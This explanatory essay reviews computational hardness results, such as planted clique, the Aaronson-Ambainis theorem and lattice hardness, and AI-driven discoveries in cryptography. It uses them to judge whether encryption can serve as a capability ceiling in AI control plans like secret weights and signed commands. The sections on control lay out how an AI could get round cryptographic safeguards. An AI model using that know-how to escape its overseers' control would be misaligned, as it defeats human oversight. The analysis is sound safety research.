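Real inputs often have structure that the instances in hardness proofs lack. For example, when distances are measured in straight lines on a plane, cities that are close together are at similar distances from every other city. In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora used this structure to find tours within any chosen percentage of the shortest length in polynomial time.

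Arora's method puts a square around the cities and divides it into four smaller squares, then keeps dividing until each square contains at most one city. It considers only tours that cross the sides of squares at evenly spaced gates, and only a few times per side. Such a tour can enter and leave a square in few enough ways that a program can tabulate the best route for each. The program starts with the smallest squares and combines their tables four at a time. Using the gates makes the tour longer, but shifting the whole grid by a random amount first keeps the extra length small on average.

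An approximation scheme is a method that works for every error ε > 0 and takes polynomial time for each fixed ε. *A Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP* (Kisfaludi-Bak, Nederlof and Węgrzycki, 2025) gives one that takes 2^O(1/ε) × n log n steps for n points in the plane. In d dimensions, the exponent becomes O(1/ε^(d−1)). The scheme improves on a 1998 method, whose first factor in the plane was (1/ε)^O(1/ε), by varying how coarsely it simplifies the tour in each area, depending on how sparse the tour is there. The table shows this factor in the plane, with the unspecified constants set to 1.

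| Error allowed | 1998 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10¹⁰ | 1,024 |
| 5% | 10²⁶ | 1 million |
| 2% | 10⁸⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 1% | 10²⁰⁰ | 10³⁰ |

Even the newer method couldn't guarantee a tour within 1% of optimal in practice. It also doesn't apply to the Korean tour, because walking times depend on the roads. So approximation schemes prove that some natural inputs are easier than the worst case, but they don't explain why LKH does so well. Faster schemes may exist, since the paper's matching lower bound assumes Gap-ETH, which is false.

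### Adding noise to the worst case

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why some algorithms with terrible worst cases work well in practice. An adversary chooses the worst input x, and then small random noise changes its numbers. The smoothed running time is

max over x of E[T(x + σg)],

where T is the running time, g is random noise, σ is the size of the noise and E is the average over the noise. With σ = 0 this is the ordinary worst case. If the smoothed running time is low, bad inputs may still exist, but they are so isolated that a little measurement error usually turns them into easy ones.

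The simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs such as the travelling salesman relaxation, takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed inputs. But Spielman and Teng proved that a version of it has a smoothed running time polynomial in the input size and 1/σ.

Random noise in the values of items can make it easier to find the most valuable set that fits in a bag. One algorithm adds items one at a time and keeps only the undominated selections, meaning those for which no other selection is both lighter and more valuable. If n items weigh 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each is worth exactly its weight, a heavier selection is always more valuable, so the algorithm has to keep all 2ⁿ selections. René Beier and Berthold Vöcking proved in 2003 that if the values contain random noise, the expected number of undominated selections is only polynomial in n.

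Noise doesn't make every problem easy. Beier and Vöcking later showed that, for a large class of optimization problems, noise gives a polynomial running time only if the problem is already easy when all its numbers are small. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even when every distance is 1 or 2, so noisy distances don't make the exact optimum quick to find, unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. Neural network verification also stays hard when the weights are noisy, as Soltanalian's result shows. Smoothed analysis is irrelevant if someone deliberately constructs hard instances and nothing disturbs them afterwards.

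### Cliques in random networks

Some problems seem to be hard even on typical random inputs. In a network of n nodes where a coin toss decides whether each pair is linked, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ n members. A greedy method picks any node, keeps only its neighbours, and repeats with those that remain. Each pick roughly halves the number of candidates, so the method stops at about log₂ n members, half the optimum. Richard Karp asked for a better fast algorithm in 1976. Gamarnik (2025), in *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel*, reports that nobody has found one, and that nobody has proved the task hard either, even assuming P ≠ NP. For worst-case networks, however, P ≠ NP implies that no fast algorithm can guarantee a clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest, for any ε > 0.

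The planted clique problem grew out of this failure. Its input is a coin-toss network in which k randomly chosen nodes have all been linked to one another, and the task is to detect this added clique or find its members. Exhaustive search succeeds once k is noticeably larger than 2 log₂ n, but it takes more than polynomial time. All known polynomial-time algorithms require k to be at least a constant times √n.

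A large planted clique is easy to spot. In a network of a million nodes, an ordinary node has about 500,000 links, with a standard deviation of 500. Members of a planted clique of 10,000 have about 5,000 extra links each, or ten standard deviations. Members of a clique of 300 have only about 150 extra, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is too few to identify them by their link counts.

Better algorithms combine evidence from many links. Kunisky and Mao (2026) do this with small patterns such as trees in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*. For each possible copy of a pattern, their algorithms multiply together +1 for each link that is present and −1 for each that is missing, then add up the products. In a purely random network these products average zero, and a planted clique raises the total. The algorithms can also guess a few clique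 members and search only among the nodes linked to all of them. Each correct guess halves the network without shrinking the rest of the clique, but finding one takes about √n attempts.

| Size of clique found | For a million nodes | Running time before September 2026 | Running time now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607√n | 607 | n² | n² |
| 0.332√n | 332 | n³ | n^2.37 |
| 0.152√n | 152 | n⁴ | n^3.25 |
| 0.076√n | 76 | n⁵ | n^4.20 |

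The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds when k is at most n^(1/2−ε), for any fixed ε > 0. The conjecture is false if P = NP, but nobody has derived it from P ≠ NP. Researchers have proved that particular families of algorithms fail, including a standard random local search, methods that use only statistical averages, tests based on low-degree polynomials, and sum-of-squares relaxations. Cryptographers still rely on the conjecture. Ghosal, Hair and colleagues (2026), in *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, combine a version of it with a second conjecture to build an encryption scheme.

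The failure of low-degree polynomial tests became weaker evidence of hardness in July 2026. These tests add up products of a limited number of link values, as in counting triangles. A 2018 conjecture held that if all such tests fail on a suitably symmetric and noisy problem, every polynomial-time algorithm fails too. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) constructs random networks whose links, examined few enough at a time, are distributed exactly like coin tosses. Yet a fast algorithm recognises these networks by computing the rank of a table derived from the links, even after noise has replaced a small fixed share of the links. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) describes earlier exceptions, several of which also use algebraic structure or error-correcting codes. Planted cliques have no known structure of this kind, so the planted clique conjecture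 survives, but the failure of low-degree tests is no longer an adequate substitute for a proof of hardness.

The conjecture also has little bearing on networks of realistic size. With ε = 0.01, it covers cliques of n^0.49 nodes, or 871 nodes in a network of a million. According to the table, a fast algorithm finds even smaller cliques, of 332 nodes, in a network that size. By the same formulas, n^0.49 falls below the 0.332√n that the algorithm finds only when the network has more than about 10⁴⁸ nodes.

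### The overlap gap property

Some researchers explain the difficulty of random problems by how their good solutions are arranged. Gamarnik traces this idea to work on random formulas with K variables per clause. For large K, such formulas almost always have a satisfying assignment if there are fewer than about 2^K × ln 2 clauses per variable, which is about 727,000 for K = 20. The best known fast algorithms find satisfying assignments only up to about 2^K × (ln K)/K clauses per variable, or 157,000 for K = 20. Near this lower limit, the satisfying assignments break up into clusters that are far apart.

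The overlap gap property makes this precise. *The Overlap Gap Property* (2021) defines an instance as having the property if, for fixed numbers μ > 0 and ν₁ < ν₂, any two solutions with values within μ of the optimum are either at most ν₁ apart or at least ν₂ apart. For example, two near-best cliques might share almost all their members or very few, but never half.

This property makes stable algorithms fail. An algorithm is stable if its output changes only slightly when its input does. Suppose a stable algorithm finds near-best cliques in almost all random networks. We run it on one network, then replace that network's links one at a time with those of a second, independent network, running the algorithm again after each change. The first and last cliques have little in common. Because the output changes gradually, some clique along the way must share about half its members with the first.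 But a stronger version of the property, which also compares solutions to related networks, rules out two near-best cliques with that much overlap, so no stable algorithm can find near-best cliques in almost all random networks.

According to *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness*, the resulting limit for random networks is that no stable algorithm finds cliques larger than (1 + 1/√2) log₂ n, or about 1.71 log₂ n. For independent sets in sparse random networks, *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (2025) credits Gamarnik and Sudan with the original result, which used the same factor and applied to local algorithms, which decide whether to include a node by looking only at its surroundings. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág later lowered the limit for local algorithms to half the optimum, which the greedy method already achieves, by considering several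 solutions at once. *Stable and Online Algorithms for Random Matrix Discrepancy* (2026) mentions related limits for low-degree and message-passing algorithms, and for online algorithms, which must make each decision before seeing the rest of the input.

Size matters here too, because the limit excludes nothing in a network of a million nodes. At that size, 1.71 log₂ n is 34, but the expected number of cliques with 34 members in such a network is less than 0.001, so the largest clique almost certainly has 33 or fewer.

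A problem can have the overlap-gap property and still be easy for some algorithms. Gaussian elimination quickly solves systems of equations that specify whether an even or odd number of variables are true, even though these systems can have the property. Many researchers treated these equations as an algebraic oddity until *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) proved that finding the shortest path between two points in a random network also has it. Route planners find shortest paths all the time. *The Quantum Overlap Gap Property and Algorithmic Hardness* (2026) accepts that other efficient algorithms may exist despite such a barrier, but argues that they would often have to use a problem's structure in a fundamentally new way. This is some evidence that such problems are difficult, though AI systems found new methods for several old problems in autumn 2026.

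### A limit that holds on most inputs

The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem applies to most inputs and needs no unproved assumption. It limits how many reads of the input a quantum computer can save over an ordinary one. An ordinary computer reads one bit at a time, while a quantum computer can spread a single read over many positions. *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009) posed the underlying conjecture. In November 2026, Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof found by its research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model.

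Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question after T reads. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, shows that an ordinary algorithm can estimate its probability of answering "yes" to within ε, on all but a share δ of inputs, with at most

(4T)⁸ × ε⁻¹⁴ × δ⁻⁸

reads. This is polynomial in T, so a quantum computer can't save exponentially many reads on typical inputs.

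The argument uses the fact that the probability of "yes" is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The other bits have influences of 0.02 or less. Once we read x₄, we know whether the value lies between 0.1 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.9, so we can estimate it to within 0.15.

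The theorem guarantees that a polynomial of degree d with values between 0 and 1 and variance v has a bit with influence at least (v/d)⁷, however many bits there are. The ordinary algorithm reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value and repeats until the polynomial is nearly constant. The number of reads is limited because the influences of all the bits add up to at most 2T at the start, and each read lowers the expected total by the influence of the bit read.

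*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) finds an influential bit by assigning weights to the bits at each input. The weights are chosen so that changing the polynomial's value by some amount requires flipping bits with at least that much total weight. Agarwal and Ben-David had shown that a total weight of about d² is enough. The new step is to prove that if the total weight is this small at every input, some bit must have a large influence. Lean has checked the original proof, and *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another.

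An algorithm's running time can be far greater than the number of reads it makes. A computer can read a 2,048-bit number in 2,048 reads, but all the difficulty of factoring it comes afterwards, so the theorem implies nothing about factoring. The ordinary algorithm may also need an enormous amount of computation to choose which bit to read next. Aaronson and Ambainis showed that the simulation could also be fast if a formula's satisfying assignments could be counted in polynomial time, which hardly anyone expects.

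Aaronson (2026) stresses in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the limit doesn't affect Shor's factoring algorithm, whose key step reads a repeating pattern, or the simulation of quantum physics. It also doesn't extend to search problems, whose answers are more than "yes" or "no". Yamakawa and Zhandry found a search problem that a quantum computer solves on random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than a classical computer.

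"Most inputs" originally meant most strings of independent fair coin tosses. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026) had already proved the fair-coin version of the conjecture equivalent to versions for biased coins and for strings with a fixed share of ones, so the theorem covers those distributions too.

The explicit bound is useful only for enormous inputs. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 6.6 × 10³⁴ reads, and reading the whole of any input a computer can store would take fewer. The bound can matter when a program computes the input's bits on demand. For example, a function with 200-bit arguments has 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible arguments.

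### What a ceiling on typical instances must specify

To establish a limit on performance for typical instances, someone must specify a distribution and a size, and show that the task is hard for that distribution at that size. "Road maps" isn't a distribution, because it doesn't specify how likely each map is. The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem gives an explicit bound for specific distributions, but it bounds the number of reads, not running time. The planted clique conjecture concerns running time on a specific distribution, but it is unproved and doesn't specify a size.

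The claim must also state how often a system may succeed. In the version of the planted clique conjecture that Ghosal and colleagues use, the probability that a fast algorithm reports a clique may differ by up to one third between networks with a planted clique and networks without one. If both kinds are equally common, the conjecture allows a fast algorithm to be right two thirds of the time. A safety argument would usually need a much lower success rate.

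This requirement is stricter when attackers can choose their target. Suppose 90% of instances are hard and an attacker can choose among ten independent ones. All ten are hard with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker has about a 65% chance of finding at least one easy instance. If 99.9% of instances are hard, that chance falls to about 1%.

Without a theorem showing that random instances are hard, developers can test the best available solvers on random instances of increasing size and extrapolate. This gives them a specific instance size and running time, but only for the solvers they tested. Lattice cryptography has stronger support, because its designers can prove that some of its random instances are at least as hard as the worst case of a related problem.

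## Encryption as a ceiling that lies inside a gap

Many plans for controlling powerful AI assume that no AI can break sound encryption, though no theorem supports this. If the assumption is true, people can keep a model's weights secret, restrict a machine to software they have signed, and send it orders that nobody can forge, however intelligent. The problems behind encryption lie in the gap between what known fast algorithms can solve and what hardness proofs rule out. Even a proof that these problems are hard in the worst case would not be enough, because keys are chosen at random and the random instances could still be easy.

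### Mathematical limits on a superintelligence

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro base a safety plan on mathematical limits. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They want powerful AI to run only on hardware that requires a proof that each program meets a specification before running it. A simple checker would reject any program whose proof contains an error, so an untrusted AI could write both the program and the proof. The hardware would also rely on cryptography and would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it.

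Critics have focused on the physical world. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that a proof applies only to a symbolic model. To prove that a machine will never help someone make a dangerous virus, we would need an accurate model of biology and detailed measurements of the world, and we have neither. The objection is weaker against narrower uses, such as proving that a program never writes outside its own memory.

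The plan's use of cryptography has a separate weakness, because the security of a key usually rests on a conjecture that an AI might refute, whereas a correct proof stays correct whatever an AI discovers.

One form of encryption, the one-time pad, is provably secure. It combines a message with a random key of the same length. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well under some key, so no amount of computing reveals the right one. But the two sides must first share a secret key as long as everything they will ever send.

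In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. The public key contains enough information to determine the private one, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could always find it. The system is secure only if finding the private key takes too long, and a proof that no fast algorithm can find it would also prove P ≠ NP.

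### The closest vector problem

Large quantum computers could break the public-key systems that most of the internet has used until now. Post-quantum encryption is meant to resist these computers, and most of it uses lattices.

A lattice is a regular pattern of dots, made up of every dot that can be reached from a starting dot by combining a few fixed steps, forwards or backwards. On squared paper, for example, the steps could be 4 squares right and 1 up, and 1 right and 4 up. These two steps are a basis for the lattice. Given a cross anywhere on the sheet, the closest vector problem (CVP) is to find the dot nearest to it. An approximation ratio of γ allows a dot up to γ times as far from the cross as the nearest one.

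We can see the answer on paper, but a computer gets only the basis and the position of the cross. Suppose the cross is 6 squares right of the first dot and 5 up. That is 1.27 times the first step plus 0.93 times the second. Rounding both numbers to 1 leads to the dot at (5, 5), one square from the cross.

The same lattice has other bases. Steps of (14, 11) and (19, 16) produce the same dots, although they point in nearly the same direction. Getting from the first dot to the cross takes 0.07 of the first step and 0.27 of the second. Both numbers now round to zero, so the answer is the first dot, which is 7.8 squares from the cross.

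A quick procedure turns a bad basis into a good one in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do this well in several hundred. In 1997 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Shai Halevi proposed an encryption scheme based directly on this difficulty. The public key was a bad basis for a lattice, and the private key was a good basis for the same lattice. The sender encoded a message as a lattice point and shifted the point slightly, and the receiver used the good basis to recover the original point.

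### Three ratios on one scale

Let n be the rank of the lattice, the number of vectors in its basis. For two decades, the strongest NP-hardness results for CVP covered only ratios that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n. OpenAI then proved hardness for the ratio n^(1/400). In August 2026, Song's *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* raised the ratio to n^(1/2−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

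At the other end of the scale, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of 2ⁿ, as Huang, Ko and Wang note in *On the (Classical and Quantum) Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate CVP and Max-Cut*. Later methods achieve slightly lower but still nearly exponential ratios. Lattice encryption needs lattice problems to be hard at ratios between these extremes, such as n^1.5 for Oded Regev's 2005 scheme. The table sets n to 1,000 and ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

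| Ratio | Value at n = 1,000 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/400) | 1.02 | NP-hard for CVP (OpenAI) |
| n^0.49 | 30 | NP-hard for CVP (Song) |
| √n | 32 | NP-hardness would imply NP = coNP |
| n^1.5 | 31,623 | Regev's scheme needs hardness here |
| 2ⁿ | 10³⁰¹ | A polynomial-time algorithm achieves it |

The ratio that encryption needs is in the open range. A fast algorithm with a ratio of n^1.5 would undermine Regev's scheme without contradicting any theorem, and P could still differ from NP. Other ways of bounding the running time don't cover this ratio either. Huang and colleagues connect the time needed for CVP to that for Max-Cut, but their exponential bounds apply only to constant ratios.

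Even inside the excluded range, the theorems concern lattices far larger than those used in practical encryption, which have ranks of roughly a thousand. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector Within n^(1/8−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (2026), an earlier version of Song's paper, gives the sizes. OpenAI's reduction turns a formula into a lattice of rank about N⁴⁰¹. N is more than 100 even for the shortest formula, so the smallest lattice has rank at least 10⁸⁰², ignoring constants. The earlier version of Song's proof needs a rank of about N⁴⁵ to show hardness for n^0.1, still at least 10⁹⁰.

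### Why the hardness proofs stop near √n

Song's bound is probably close to the largest ratio for which CVP is NP-hard. In the yes-or-no version, we have to decide whether a cross is within distance r of some lattice point or more than γr away from all of them. A "near" answer has a short proof, which is the nearby point itself. Dorit Aharonov and Regev found that a "far" answer also has a short proof if γ is at least C√n, for some constant C.

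Aharonov and Regev's proof is a list of waves, each with a crest at every lattice point. A checker can confirm this from the basis alone, and also confirms that the waves, taken together, don't rise and fall too quickly in any direction. If the cross is near a lattice point, it is near a crest of every wave, so the average height of the waves there is high. A low average therefore shows that the cross is far from every lattice point. Aharonov and Regev proved that a suitable list exists whenever the cross is more than C√n × r away.

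A problem with short proofs for both answers belongs to NP and to coNP. If such a problem were NP-hard, the two classes would be equal, and every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of its unsatisfiability. Hardly any complexity theorist expects this. Even better reductions are therefore unlikely to prove NP-hardness at the ratios that encryption needs, since both answers have short proofs there.

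This barrier limits hardness proofs, but it doesn't show that CVP is easy at those ratios. Factoring is in a similar position. Whether the answer to "Does this number have a factor between 2 and k?" is yes or no, it has a short proof, because the number's prime factorization settles the question. So factoring is unlikely to be NP-hard, yet nobody has published a classical polynomial-time algorithm for it.

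### From the worst case to random keys

Encryption also needs the average-case assumption that almost all keys generated by a stated random procedure are hard to break. NP-hardness doesn't imply this. In 1999 Phong Nguyen showed that decrypting messages in the 1997 scheme of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Halevi reduces to solving a special form of CVP that is much easier than the general problem, so the worst-case hardness of CVP didn't protect the scheme.

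Miklós Ajtai had found a way around this difficulty in 1996. He proved that an algorithm for solving random instances of a certain problem could be used to find short vectors in every lattice. A modern version works roughly as follows.

1. Take any lattice with a basis of long vectors. The basis divides space into identical cells, which are parallelograms in the two-dimensional drawing. Divide each cell into q equal parts along every basis vector, and label each part with n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1.
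2. Draw a random arrow from the origin, much shorter than the basis vectors but long enough that it is almost equally likely to end in any part of a cell. The label of that part is then random, whichever lattice we started with.
3. Collect many labels and give them to the algorithm for random instances. It finds small whole-number multipliers, such as 1, 0 and −1, for which the labels add up to a multiple of q in every position.
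4. Add up the arrows with the same multipliers. Only the small distances within the parts are left over, so the sum ends close to a lattice point. Because the arrows are short and the multipliers small, this point is close to the origin, and it gives a lattice vector shorter than the ones in the basis. Repeat with the improved basis.

The vectors must be long enough to hide which lattice they came from, and adding many of them produces an even longer one. The procedure therefore stops once its vectors are within a factor of some power of n of the shortest possible length. Because of this loss, schemes with such a guarantee need the problem to be hard to approximate even at ratios as large as n^1.5.

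Regev's scheme uses a related problem called learning with errors (LWE), in which an attacker must recover secret numbers from equations that are slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and we keep only remainders after division by 17. Twice the first number plus seven times the second is 41, which leaves 7, but the published answer might be 8. If the answers were exact, Gaussian elimination would find the secret quickly. But each step of elimination also combines the errors, which grow until they hide the secret. Regev proved that a fast algorithm for random LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm that approximates short-vector problems on every lattice to within a ratio of about n^1.5.

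A worst-case to average-case reduction thus rules out the case where the general problem is hard but random keys are easy to break, though it doesn't show that the general problem is hard. Finding short vectors is no harder than CVP at the same ratio and may be easier, so Song's bound doesn't apply to it, even below √n. The reduction is also too inefficient to guarantee anything about a key of practical size. Designers choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attack needs.

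Error-correcting codes show how little a worst-case bound can add to the evidence that encryption is secure without such a reduction. Song also proved that finding the nearest codeword, the equivalent of CVP for binary codes of length n, is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of n^(1−ε). A polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of roughly n/log n, so the gap in the power of n has closed. HQC, which the US standards institute NIST chose as a backup standard, relies on decoding being hard. But its keys come from random codes with extra structure, which Song's theorem doesn't cover.

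### Factoring records in September 2026

RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, depends on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September. Both used AI coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors.

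The standard estimate for the cost of factoring a number N with the best published classical method is

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. Weis considers keys of that size vulnerable to many organisations with large numbers of data-centre processors. A 2,048-bit number, a common size today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Better engineering can therefore make a particular key size unsafe without disproving the assumption that factoring is hard. The formula covers only the published method, and a better method could make larger keys unsafe too.

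### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which it had found with unreleased Claude models. A general lattice of rank n takes about n² numbers to describe. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for exchanging keys and signing data, save space by using patterned blocks of numbers. Each row of a block shifts the previous row one place to the right and moves the last number to the front with its sign changed, so (1, 2, 3, 4) is followed by (−4, 1, 2, 3), and one row determines the whole block.

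CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) × log n),

where n is now the size of a block, k measures how many blocks there are, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. For a fixed k, this grows faster than any polynomial in n but far more slowly than an exponential. Before this, the experts had expected the quantum security of these lattices to grow much faster with n.

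CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version of either standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. Older attacks need vastly less computation than that and are still far from feasible. The standards use n = 256, for which the formula would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, operations, a number that sounds feasible, but only with every constant set to 1 and k ignored. The standards also keep n fixed and increase k to provide more security, while Anthropic's speedup applies as n grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys in a hurry is riskier.

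The theoretical damage is more serious. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, written just before the paper appeared, concluded that these structured problems can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. When NIST chose its standards in 2022, he asked why people didn't accept larger keys in return for less structure, and he never got a satisfying answer. He added in a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), that the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the extra computation needed to increase k. CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon.

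A worst-case to average-case reduction gives structured lattices little protection against Anthropic's algorithm. The reduction shows only that random keys are as hard to break as the worst structured lattice, and the algorithm exploits the structure itself. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on general lattices and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that three other papers released the same day increased confidence in general lattices, which are less efficient.

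CIRG also mentions separate classical attacks on structured lattices that take slightly less than exponential time and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The refutation made no difference to solving 3-SAT formulas of practical size, but within weeks its techniques were being used in a different part of cryptography.

### Weaknesses that remain unpublished

The lattice algorithm wasn't the only discovery. According to Otto, The Guardian reported on 28 November that AI laboratories were holding back findings that might threaten the security of the whole internet. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government.

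Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

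The statement doesn't name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026) collects what others have said. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed and advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common basis for public keys, is affected. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that RSA might still do as a stopgap. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be this urgent only with a much better quantum computer. These are inferences from the advisory's wording, and the companies have confirmed none of them.

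### What a safety argument can take from encryption

Encryption makes it unusually easy to state a complete capability ceiling. For example, one could claim that no attacker using fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ operations can recover a randomly generated ML-KEM-768 key with probability above one in a million before 2035. The standard specifies exactly how to generate the keys. No one has proved such a claim, and the evidence for it is that capable people and programs have tried to break keys of that type and failed.

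The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defends this kind of evidence in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), arguing that confidence should come from a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but most cryptographers would agree with her on this point. However, the weaknesses described in the joint statement had always existed, and the public research record contained no sign of them. Decades of failed attacks by people are weaker evidence if AI systems can search much further, and the best attack on a system may now be one that a company or government keeps secret.

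A safety case therefore needs to cite recent attempts by the strongest available AI systems. CIRG asks AI laboratories to publish what they tried, which schemes resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Without knowing the effort, it is hard to tell whether an attack failed because the scheme is strong or because nobody spent long on it.

Developers can also reduce their dependence on any one assumption. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. If two schemes each had a 5% chance of failing during the relevant period, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. But the spread of methods from 3-SAT to lattices suggests that one new technique might weaken both, so 0.25% is too optimistic.

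*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the ability to replace algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. Quick replacement works well for signatures. If a machine accepts only signed commands, its operators can switch to a new signature scheme when the old one weakens, provided they learn of the weakness before an attacker uses it. Replacement is less effective for secrets because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and changing the algorithm doesn't protect the copies they already hold. Anyone who encrypts a model's weights or instructions for a weapon today needs that particular key to stay secure for as long as the contents are dangerous.

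## Estimating how long a bound or a gap will last

A capability ceiling in a safety case needs an end date and a list of events that would end it sooner. Assessors used to have little evidence beyond how long a bound had stood. Since October 2026 they have also had a large record of AI attempts on open problems, including successes, failures and errors.

### OpenAI's October release as data

*OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model attempted about 4,000 research problems. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them, including the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (UGC). Most of the figures in the table come from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), a review posted four days later.

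| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372, or 9% |
| Of these, full solutions according to OpenAI | 63% |
| Of these, solutions of special cases only | 27% |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 |
| Share with a Lean proof | 42% |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Other manuscripts repaired by 10 October | 14 |
| Average cost per result | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 |

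The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a 45% success rate, so the rate probably depends a lot on which problems one includes.

Leech and colleagues estimated the cost by converting into dollars the average computation per result reported in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average covers only the successes. At least one of the most famous results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, also came from a different procedure that probably used far more computation.

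The withdrawn and repaired manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error caused all three withdrawals by invalidating the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Errors spread through a release like this because its papers rely on one another, so an assessor should check every new result that a bound depends on. The new limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover are safer than most in this respect because they have separate direct proofs.

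The true error rate is probably higher than 2.4%. Nobody could have read 719 papers in four days, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* predicted that checking them would take months if not years. It also quotes Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, who couldn't point to a specific flaw in several papers because they were too vague to count as proofs. So if a paper has no Lean version, the absence of a reported error is weak evidence that it is correct. OpenAI keeps a public history of corrections, which an assessor should check for the relevant paper on the day of the assessment.

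### What a Lean certificate settles

Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports 300 main results with Lean proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions in the file, so it would reject a proof containing a sign error like the one behind the withdrawals.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Suppose someone formalises the claim that a fast algorithm finds the best assignment for every Max-3SAT formula, but leaves out the running time. The formal statement is then true, because exhaustive search finds the best assignment. Lean will accept a proof of it, but that proof won't show that a fast algorithm exists.

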